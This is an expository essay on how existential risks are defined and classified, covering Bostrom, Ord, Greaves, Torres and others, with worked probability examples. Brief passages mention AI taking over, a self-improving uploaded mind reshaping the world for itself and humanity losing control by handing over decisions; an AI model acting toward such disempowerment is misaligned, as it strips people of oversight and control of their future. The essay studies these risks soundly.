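# Existential risk as a category: how threats to humanity's future are defined and classified, and why their study was slow to organise

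## What an existential risk is

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will come to an end, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Nuclear war, an engineered plague and the impact of a large asteroid are familiar candidates. A world government that nobody could ever overthrow is another, even if it killed no one. These threats have very little in common as physical or political events. The argument for grouping them is that each would cause a loss that affects everyone and that no later generation could repair.

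The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately wider than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if our descendants changed so much, through evolution or technology, that biologists would no longer class them as the same species, this need not be a disaster. "Potential" means roughly the range of good futures still open to humanity. This term is vaguer, and some philosophers, including Hilary Greaves in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, have asked whether the definition should rest on some other measure of loss.

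### Scope and intensity

Bostrom arrived at his definition by first classifying ordinary risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a region or a people, or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member, and it is either endurable or terminal. This gives six combinations, and Bostrom gave everyday or historical examples for five.

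| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable risk can do terrible damage, but its victims recover or find ways to live with the result. A terminal risk either destroys its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. Bostrom counted death, severe permanent brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal for a person, and genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity, which could die out or live on in a condition that closes off nearly everything it might have become.

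Read literally, this grid puts ageing in the same cell as extinction, because ageing affects all of humankind and is terminal for each person. But humanity does not die out when its individual members age and die. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives this difference between a lineage and its members as Bostrom's reason for adding another level of scope, which he first called "transgenerational". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) discusses the 2008 version of the grid, in which this level covered the present population and every generation that could come to exist.

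By 2013 Bostrom had split that level in two: trans-generational risks, which affect numerous generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. On the severity axis, he added "imperceptible" below "endurable" and replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which means causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk must be at least crushing in severity and at least pan-generational in scope. Bostrom set these as minimums because worse risks are conceivable, such as fates worse than death. His examples in the larger grid range from the loss of one hair to an "ephemeral global tyranny", and they include ageing, which he did not classify as an existential risk.

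The main advantage of the new labels is that they separate duration from severity. In 2002 the word "terminal" covered both how bad the harm was and whether it would ever end. Some cases still can't be classified by the labels alone. If nobody ever cured ageing, it too would affect every future generation, but it is still excluded from the category on the view that humanity would continue with its prospects intact.

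### Four terms that people confuse

Writers on existential risk often blur the distinction between a risk and the event it threatens. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites a paper on pandemics that assumed each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that means a chance of a chance. The intended meaning was presumably that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end humanity, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

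An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. One form is human extinction, in which all humans die without successors who carry on what mattered about humanity. Another is unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation falls and some people survive, but their descendants never rebuild it, perhaps because the disaster destroyed a resource they would have needed. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, counts such a collapse as existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains, provided that most of humanity's potential is gone. Civilisation can also survive an existential catastrophe without collapsing, and Bostrom gives outcomes of this kind their own names in his classification.

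Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković used the much looser term "global catastrophic risk" for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The term applies whether or not humanity could recover, so it covers many disasters that are not existential.

Three imaginary cases show how these ideas differ. In the first, a pandemic kills half of humanity. This would be the deadliest event in recorded history and a global catastrophe, but not extinction, since about four billion people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. Whether the same death toll also amounted to an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors managed to do next. It would if the deaths brought down farming, power and government together and nobody ever restored them, an outcome called unrecoverable collapse, but not if the survivors rebuilt, even over several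 centuries.

A tyranny that ruled the whole world for ten years would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom considered a nearly identical case, a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, and classed it as a global endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such a regime could well be terminal for a persecuted people.

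If the same tyranny were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe because it would rule out every better future. This would be true even if humanity survived and civilisation did not collapse; the factories and laboratories might run very well. Bostrom suggests that a regime could make its own overthrow impossible by means such as universal surveillance and chemical control of the brain. But a citizen in the fifth year of the regime could not tell whether it was temporary or permanent. The concept is awkward to apply to events while they are still going on, because whether they count as existential depends on a forecast.

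### Probability when nobody knows

Past frequencies are little help in estimating the probability of an event that can happen only once. Bostrom therefore uses probability in the epistemic sense: the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now. In his example, even an empty cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

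The first test of an atomic bomb, which the United States carried out in New Mexico in July 1945 under the name Trinity, is a real example. Some of the scientists involved had asked beforehand whether the heat of the explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might set off further fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, worried about this at one point. Colleagues found persuasive reasons why it could not happen, and by the morning of the test it had become a subject for jokes. Even so, when James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw a flash much longer and brighter than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

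Physicists have since settled the question. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the central argument of a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists: heated air always loses more energy as radiation than the nuclear reactions in it can supply, so the reaction dies out. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that no explosion of any size could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans as they actually are.

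Bostrom nonetheless calls the Trinity test the first human-made existential risk. Igniting the atmosphere was impossible, but nobody knew that for certain beforehand, and people have to decide based on what they know. On this view, the size of a risk depends on what is known at the time. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was greatest before anyone had done the calculations, and it shrank as the results came in, even though the atmosphere itself had not changed. The risk is judged by what a reasonable observer would believe, so fearing the end of the world without evidence does not make it an existential risk.

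The 1946 report presents a reassuring calculation, but it ends by describing its argument as complex and its experimental basis as unsatisfactory, and it calls for more work. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats this kind of doubt mathematically, in response to a newer fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth.

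Suppose that scientists calculate the chance of some catastrophe as one in a billion. That figure holds only if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The scientists have supplied only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is right. Ord and colleagues then suppose that there is a one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw in the argument, and that if there is a flaw, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, and adding the scientists' estimate brings the total to just over that. The total is a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Some risk likewise remains when experts call a catastrophe impossible, because their argument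 may be flawed.

When experts put a danger at one in a billion, correcting a mistake in their estimate will nearly always raise it, because there is almost no room below it. In general, though, a mistake could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than they thought.

The assumption about flaws is mild. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them checked as strictly as the best do. Mistakes can also be very simple. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The other assumption is much less certain, because nobody really knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument against it fails in some unspecified way. The result depends heavily on that probability. If it is one in a million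 instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, only double the first estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs must be rough, and the advice they can still support is fairly modest. A very small number from a single argument deserves suspicion, and a second, independent argument helps more than a more precise version of the first.

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An extra one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion lives is therefore an expected loss of 8,000 lives, not counting the people who would have been born later. The same extra chance of a house fire would hardly be worth discussing.

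Even remote threats can therefore deserve attention, but the bottom corner of Bostrom's grid groups asteroids, wars, plagues and tyrannies together. Anyone who hopes to prevent them has to sort them further, whether by the kind of loss they bring, by their source in nature or human activity, or by the route from the first shock to the last. One question is how best to classify them, and another is why their study as a single subject began so late. By Bostrom's reckoning, humanity first ran an existential risk of its own making in 1945, yet in 2002 he still remarked with surprise on how little systematic work anyone had done on such risks.

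## Potential, expected value or extinction: competing definitions

An asteroid impact that killed everyone would obviously count as an existential catastrophe, but writers disagree about disasters that leave people alive, disasters with a slim chance of escape, and futures in which the survivors are not human. They have proposed three main definitions. One covers extinction alone, another covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the newest covers any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value.

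### Three definitions and their hard cases

The extinction definition is the easiest to state. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) word it as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Applying it doesn't require deciding what makes a future good, but it does need some care. Greaves starts from the extinction of the human species and refines the idea step by step. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be premature extinction. It need not be terrible if our descendants evolve into another species, or move to other planets before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. And the loss of our descendants would still count even if unrelated aliens lived on elsewhere. Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

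The extinction definition leaves out catastrophes that do severe, lasting damage without causing extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and prevents every rebellion by mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage and something else would have killed everyone if the volcano had not. Greaves adds a less dramatic case, in which climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

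Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the phrase "extinction risk" to anyone who means only extinction, because outsiders understand it at once. Researchers can also use the wider definition but study only part of what it covers. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, cites Bostrom's definition but considers only the scenarios that relate to extinction.

Bostrom's 2013 definition, probably the most often cited, covers both "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It has no separate clause for extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes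 losing potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In the story of the volcano, these definitions place the catastrophe at the takeover, where it seems to belong. They can also cover a loss that nobody feels. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer straight away, but the choice may have settled the rest of its life for the worse.

The potential definition is harder to apply if the same regime leaves a slight chance that humanity will some day escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the question of whether the takeover has destroyed humanity's potential then has no good answer, as long as potential is something that humanity either has or lacks. Their own definition is "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever people care about and want in the world. This allows for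 degrees, since such a regime destroys most of the expected value but not all of it.

But nobody can apply the expected-value definition without some probabilities and some view of what is valuable. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of the report's two authors thought it appropriate that how an event is classified should depend on one's moral framework, but granted that the extinction definition has the advantage of avoiding this difficulty. Another participant replied that frameworks can disagree sharply. For example, some believers in the Rapture, the taking up of the faithful to heaven, might consider a new world war a good thing.

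### A tyranny that ends by luck

Suppose that the best future open to humanity is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. Because the best future is not guaranteed, the expected value of the future is 60. A tyranny then takes over the whole world. It has a 90% chance of lasting for ever, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance of ending with humanity's prospects fully restored, which is worth 60. The expected value of the future is now 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 = 6. Three generations later, the regime collapses by luck, and humanity's prospects are restored. Was the tyranny's takeover an existential catastrophe?

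On the extinction definition there was not, since humanity never died out.

Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, leaving humanity a one in ten chance of recovery, and humanity does recover after three generations. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord find either answer strange in such cases. If it wasn't, the term excludes an event worth avoiding for the same reasons as existential catastrophes. If it was, a "permanent" destruction of potential lasted only three generations. Ord's definition comes closer to counting the takeover, because it explicitly includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". But a one in ten chance may not be remote, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

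The takeover was an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition, even though the regime later collapsed, because it lowered humanity's expected value by 54 points, from 60 to 6. The collapse was a separate event that raised the expected value back to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, from the word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. If the heirs had instead made their peace and closed off the last route of escape, that would have been a second existential catastrophe. The loss would have been only 6 points, but the definition measures each loss against the expected value just before it, and those 6 points were all that remained.

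Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think at least one eucatastrophe has probably happened, when life began on Earth. The later appearance of multicellular life and of intelligence may be others, to the extent that they were not inevitable. They think people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, and suggest that those who try to prepare the world for whatever may come are already doing so.

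Greaves doubts this last suggestion, because preparing for dangers looks like an ordinary way of reducing existential risk. She also shows that reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often two descriptions of the same change. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to settle other planets, which is worth 100, or fail to, which is worth 20. The expected value is 60, so success would add 40 and failure would subtract 40. Any project that makes success more likely therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If success were already 95% likely, the expected value would be 96. Success would then add only 4 while failure would subtract 76, and it would be natural to speak only of risk. If success were only 5% likely, it would add 76 while failure would subtract 4, and hope would be the more useful word.

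### Judging the loss before or after

Much of the disagreement over the lucky escape is about when to measure value. One option that Greaves considers is to wait for the outcome, and to call an event an existential catastrophe only if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This includes a tyranny that lasts for ever but not one that ends by luck. While the regime is in power, its subjects can say only that there is a 90% chance that an existential catastrophe has already happened. This may sound odd, but they would have had just as much reason to prevent the takeover beforehand.

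The wait-and-see definition has the stranger result that helping somebody across a road could be an existential catastrophe. The small delay could affect which people are later born, and a century afterwards one of them could found a permanent world tyranny. The help would then have brought about the loss. Greaves thinks one could accept this conclusion. Nobody could have foreseen the tyrant, and for all anyone knew, refusing to help was just as likely to produce one.

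One could avoid this conclusion by counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself, as people do when they judge a tsunami by how many it drowned, but that would also exclude extinction from the definition, because most of the value extinction destroys lies in the ages that would have followed. Requiring the harm to be reasonably predictable works better. Greaves observes that this is a large step towards judging events in advance, by expected value.

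Her preferred test can be written as follows:

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E_C[V] is its expected value supposing the event C happens, and E_X[V] is its expected value supposing humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction that counts as large is α. For the tyranny, the left side is 60 − 6 = 54 and the right side is α × 60. The probabilities are evidential, so like Bostrom's they depend on the evidence available at the time.

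### Learning of a catastrophe and causing one

Conditioning is the standard way in probability theory, though not the only way, to suppose that an event happens. It discards every possibility in which the event does not happen and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. This is the right way to respond to news but a bad way to find out what an event would do, because it does not distinguish between an event that causes a disaster and one that only reveals it.

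A participant in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* pointed out that if expected value depends on what people know, it collapses when they learn that a comet is about to wipe out humanity, which makes the discovery itself an existential catastrophe. The discussion also brought out an absurd implication, that people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. Greaves gives the example of a tyranny that has secretly made itself permanent while people still hope to overthrow it. Discovering the secret would make their expectations collapse, but it would not make their situation any worse.

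A simple model of an unstoppable asteroid shows the problem and how Greaves's alternative, called imaging, fixes it. The model has 1,000 equally likely possible worlds. In 10 of them an asteroid is on its way to destroy humanity, and astronomers announce it in 9 of those 10. The other 990 have no such asteroid, but in one of them astronomers mistakenly announce one. The future is worth 60 in a world without the asteroid and 0 in a doomed world.

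| State of the world | Original weight | After conditioning on an announcement | After imaging on an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, announced | 9 | 900 | 10 |
| Asteroid, not announced | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No asteroid, false alarm | 1 | 100 | 990 |
| No asteroid, no announcement | 989 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | **59.4** | **6** | **59.4** |

Conditioning on the announcement leaves only the ten worlds where it is made. Nine of them are doomed, so the expected value drops from 59.4 to 6. This is the same as under the tyranny, so the announcement seems to be about as bad.

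Imaging keeps every world, but replaces each one without an announcement with the world that would have resulted if the astronomers had made one and everything earlier had stayed the same. If several worlds could have resulted, the original world's probability is divided among them according to their chances. An announcement doesn't cause an asteroid, so the 989 worlds with no asteroid and no announcement become worlds with a false alarm. The one world with an undetected asteroid becomes a world with a detected one. There are still 10 doomed worlds in 1,000 and the expected value is still 59.4, so the announcement is not an existential catastrophe.

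Imaging on the impact instead reduces the expected value to 0, because humanity would have died in every one of the 1,000 worlds if the asteroid had hit.

If astronomers announced an unstoppable asteroid, their announcement would be good evidence that one existed, but it would not have caused the asteroid. Imaging considers only what the announcement would cause, so it leaves this inference out. Philosophers know the distinction from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that are evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Greaves concedes that the distinction makes little practical difference here. Even if the discovery of a permanent tyranny did count as an existential catastrophe, this would probably not lead anyone to spend money on the wrong things, because nobody could make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

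Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoided the problem differently, by specifying objective probabilities, which do not change when somebody looks through a telescope. When pressed in the discussion to explain where such probabilities come from, one of them suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

Greaves examines a stricter version that uses chances in the world itself. These would have to be chances at a higher level than fundamental physics, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event changes it. Examples of higher-level chances are a coin's even chance of landing heads and the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". It is unclear which level should count, because psychology, political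 science and common sense might all give different figures.

She leans tentatively towards evidential probabilities with imaging. These also have a problem, because people's current evidence already includes past events. If a permanent tyranny took over in 2010 and everybody knew it, then supposing in 2023 that it took over changes no probabilities, so the takeover seems not to be a catastrophe. The natural reply is to use the evidence people had just before the takeover.

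### Whether potential is expected value by another name

Ord deliberately did not specify exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves considers three ways to specify this and argues that only one works.

Potential might mean the value of the best future that remains possible. In the tyranny example, this value is 100 both before and after the takeover, because humanity may escape and go on to the best future. By this definition, the takeover would destroy no potential, however slim the chance of escape. Greaves uses a version in which that chance is about 1% and finds it obvious that the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. She also doubts that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. After extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, in which case even extinction would destroy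 no potential.

Humanity's potential might instead be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. But permanent tyrannies are frightening largely because people would not follow that course. If everyone did, including the dictators, the regime would presumably soon end, so a definition that assumes good conduct leaves out much of the danger.

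The remaining reading is that potential shrinks as good futures become less likely, even while they stay possible. This makes potential the same as expected value, and Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to say so. She does not claim that her proof is conclusive, since she argues by elimination and a fourth reading of "potential" could still defeat the argument. Her objection to the first reading seems decisive, though, because a definition that leaves out a 99% chance of losing everything is no use to anyone trying to prevent that loss.

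The older word may still be worth keeping for practical reasons. One participant in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report thought the expected value definition was correct but had to be translated before anyone could use it, and preferred "potential" or "extinction" for most purposes.

### How much must be lost, and for how long

Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the idea of an existential catastrophe is similarly vague. The choice matters for the tyranny, which destroys exactly 90% of the expected value. It counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%, because her formula requires the loss to be greater than the threshold. If the chance of escape were 1%, the expected value would fall to 0.6 and the tyranny would count under either threshold.

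Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to Ord's definition. It would call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. Any threshold can miss a large loss that happens in stages. Two successive disasters that each destroy 40% of the remaining expected value destroy 64% in total, which passes a 50% threshold that neither passes alone.

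What counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on what the loss is measured against. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that the usual concept includes the case of a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies but never spreads to other stars. No one living in it would recognise a catastrophe. Defining the loss in terms of expected value does not remove this difficulty. If a small chance of settling the galaxy supplies most of the future's expected value, then an event that rules it out is an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people go on to live good lives. People who find this absurd may be rejecting the view that a larger population makes the future so much better, rather than the definition itself.

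The word "permanently" is as problematic as "drastically". Torres points out that, on a strict reading, a disaster that crippled a civilisation for billions of years would not be existential if the civilisation eventually recovered. On the expected-value definition, the same disaster could be existential if the delay destroyed enough value.

Without a permanence requirement, some brief events would count as existential catastrophes. In an example that Greaves admits is unrealistic, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than the expected number from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction. Greaves would exclude this case so that the term directs attention to realistic dangers, so her preferred definition requires "the permanent loss of a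 large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

This needs careful reading, since it will always be true that the victims suffered. She suggests asking, at each later date, whether the future from then on is still much worse than it would have been. In the sadist's case, it no longer is after 2200. But the episode was by assumption as bad as extinction, so excluding it is purely a choice about emphasis.

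Arepo would rather drop the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. Every serious setback makes humanity somewhat less likely to reach the best futures, and Arepo thinks even the 2008 financial crisis may have done so very slightly. On sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, humanity might already be in an "unrecoverable" state without anyone having noticed a catastrophe. Arepo therefore recommends estimating the expected loss from each event instead of classifying it as recoverable or unrecoverable. This approach is consistent, but it requires estimates that Arepo admits are extremely hard to make.

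### Who counts as humanity

Torres tests the definitions with two imaginary successors to humanity. The first is a wiser, fitter and kinder species that evolves from ours over millions of years. Under a definition based only on the end of our species, this is an existential catastrophe because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

In the second story, engineers copy a religious extremist's mind into a computer, where it runs much faster than a brain. It makes further copies of itself, which share its beliefs and soon become far more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily there. They are intelligent life that originated on Earth, and they have fulfilled its potential, at least if one measures potential by technology and growth. On Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, although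 Bostrom has worked hard to explain how humanity could avoid such an end. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

Torres tentatively proposes specifying that the loss must fall on the present population or any future population "that we care about". Under this definition, the extremists are a cause for alarm but the kind successors are not. Torres also separates how far a harm spreads from how long it lasts, which Bostrom's original grid combines on a single scale. A harmful inherited mutation, for example, begins with one person but may affect many generations. On this account, an existential catastrophe is global, spans the generations and is terminal in intensity.

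The weak point is the word "we", because people differ over which successors they care about as much as they do over what "potential" means. The extremist whose mind filled the computers might have welcomed the result. Torres had already objected that no fact could settle a dispute over the meaning of "potential". Transhumanists, who hope to transform human beings through technology, might measure it by growth and computing power, while an anarcho-primitivist might think that people would fulfil it by returning to hunting and gathering.

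Greaves answers the question from an impartial point of view. She argues that the replacement of humanity need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter. Even a takeover by machines that feel nothing might not be one, if the machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. In Torres's second story, then, whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on how well the extremists' future turns out, and the murder of our descendants would not settle it. Readers who think the murders should settle it are giving special weight to our own lineage, as many people would, but Greaves's definition does not include that weight.

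Another reason Ord puts humanity at the centre, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, is that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and without them nothing would push the world towards what is best or just. "Humanity" therefore includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, but not agents that arise independently, such as an intelligent species that evolved on Earth after humans had died out.

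If such a species, or some alien civilisation, would do well with the part of the universe that humans left empty, human extinction might not be overwhelmingly bad. Convergence Analysis accepts the awkward consequence that it would still be an existential catastrophe by this definition. It considered replacing "humanity's potential" with the potential for value in the universe as a whole, but decided that this would create other odd results.

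One reader of Arepo's essay thought that the terms "humanity" and "future people" lead people to forget animals, and preferred "sentient beings". Another replied that humanity's potential means the value humans can create, for animals as well as for themselves. The first reader was not persuaded that most people understand the phrase that way.

### Survival, civilisation and control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things humanity could lose, without redefining "humanity" itself: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its classification would suit other threats equally well. If every living member of *Homo sapiens* died, human civilisation and agency would end too, but survival does not guarantee either. People might live on but permanently lose the ability to maintain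 or rebuild a viable civilisation. They might also remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going, perhaps by handing over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding separate losses as if the losses were independent. Suppose humanity is certain to survive some disaster, and has a 90% chance of keeping or regaining a viable civilisation and a 90% chance of keeping or regaining control of its future. The chance of avoiding both losses is 81% if they are independent, 90% if the same circumstances would cause both, and 80% if the two could never happen together.

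The third loss reintroduces value judgements, because somebody has to decide which kinds of influence matter, and whose. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this. They also note that their treatment of extinction would have to be revised by anyone who accepts non-human successors.

Their view of permanence conflicts with the expected-value definition. They argue that an outcome is distinct from its probability, so a collapse is not irreversible just because recovery is unlikely or has not happened by a particular date. By their standard, a tyranny with a one-in-ten chance of ending has not yet permanently disempowered anyone, even though 90% of the expected value has already been lost.

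## The ways a future can be lost

An existential catastrophe could leave a lifeless planet, a few villages among ruins, or a rich and orderly tyranny. Bostrom and Ord have both classified existential catastrophes by such outcomes rather than by cause. Their schemes agree on the obvious cases but can differ when people survive in comfort or when something other than people survives.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

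In 2002 Bostrom proposed four classes, with names partly inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings whose minds, bodies and lifespans technology has greatly enhanced.

In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. One of his examples is a human mind copied into a computer, which improves itself faster than anyone can follow and then arranges the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished. This could happen through competition, if those who spent nothing on unproductive pleasures steadily displaced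 everyone else.

These classes mix up how fast a loss happens with what is lost. A slow extinction before humanity became posthuman, perhaps through a long decline in fertility, would be neither a bang nor a whimper. Bostrom classed as a crunch "technological arrest", in which technical difficulties keep humanity from ever becoming posthuman. But if nobody could ever have overcome those difficulties, it is hard to see what humanity has lost. The whimpers included both decay from within and conquest by hostile aliens, which Bostrom put there because destroying a civilisation spread across galaxies would take so long.

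### One threshold for four classes

Bostrom replaced this scheme in 2013 with one based on technological maturity, the stage at which humanity's economic output and its power over nature are nearly as great as they could feasibly become. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It need not do any of this, as long as it could do so easily and quickly.

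| Class | Technological maturity | Outcome | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Never reached | Humanity dies out first | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Never reached | Humanity survives | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realisation | Reached in a dismally flawed way | Nobody can feasibly put the flaw right | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation |
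| Subsequent ruination | Reached with good prospects | Later events ruin those prospects for good | None |

The new scheme fixes most of the earlier problems. It puts slow and sudden extinction in the same class. It defines maturity relative to what is feasible, so humanity hasn't stagnated if it gets close to a low technical ceiling. It also separates the two kinds of whimper. If the way humanity reached maturity made later decay inevitable, that is ephemeral realisation, whereas conquest by aliens after a sound start is subsequent ruination. Bostrom even counts the end of humanity as an existential success if it comes when the universe runs down, after humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

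The boundary between human extinction and permanent stagnation is unclear. A humanity that never reaches technological maturity must eventually die out without reaching it, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. If the definitions are taken literally, every permanent stagnation is therefore also a human extinction. Bostrom comes close to admitting this when he notes that recurrent collapse is not strictly never-ending, but continues for a very long time and ends in extinction. The two classes differ in how long people survive, and Bostrom doesn't specify how long they must survive for a case to count as stagnation.

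Recurrent collapse is also difficult to sustain. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur each time the survivors rebuilt, whatever they had learned. If humanity had a 10% chance of leaving the cycle after each collapse, the chance that it would still be in the cycle after fifty collapses would be about 0.5%. Plateauing needs a similarly lasting cause, such as a stable world regime that blocks new technology.

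Bostrom considers maturity so important because mature technology would make better use of matter and energy, and would reach far more of both through space settlement. He estimates that a civilisation starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Getting onto a good long-term path therefore matters much more than how well people live just after reaching maturity, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. Critics dispute whether technology should be the measure of a good future.

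### Facts and value judgements

Bostrom points out that human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination do not. An observer with no ethical views could in principle find out whether humanity had died out, or how much control over nature it had gained, but could not tell whether a mature civilisation was dismally flawed.

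He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. Nobody needs a political theory to see that a black hole isn't a democracy, but some states are impossible to classify without one. Similarly, most people would easily recognise some futures as flawed, such as one in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology stands unused.

Bostrom gave an example in 2002 of how much can depend on the judgement. If a desirable posthuman world must contain as many as possible of the people alive today, then a smooth transition to an otherwise splendid posthuman world eighty years from now would count as a shriek, because nearly all of those people would have died first. He did not try to solve this problem.

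The descriptive classes avoid such disputes, but they can include events that are not bad. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be relatively benign under some theories of value, and he says that badness is not part of the definition. The descriptive classes still depend partly on values, because choosing technological maturity as the threshold reflects a view about where most of the value lies.

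### Ord's tree

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in. It could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

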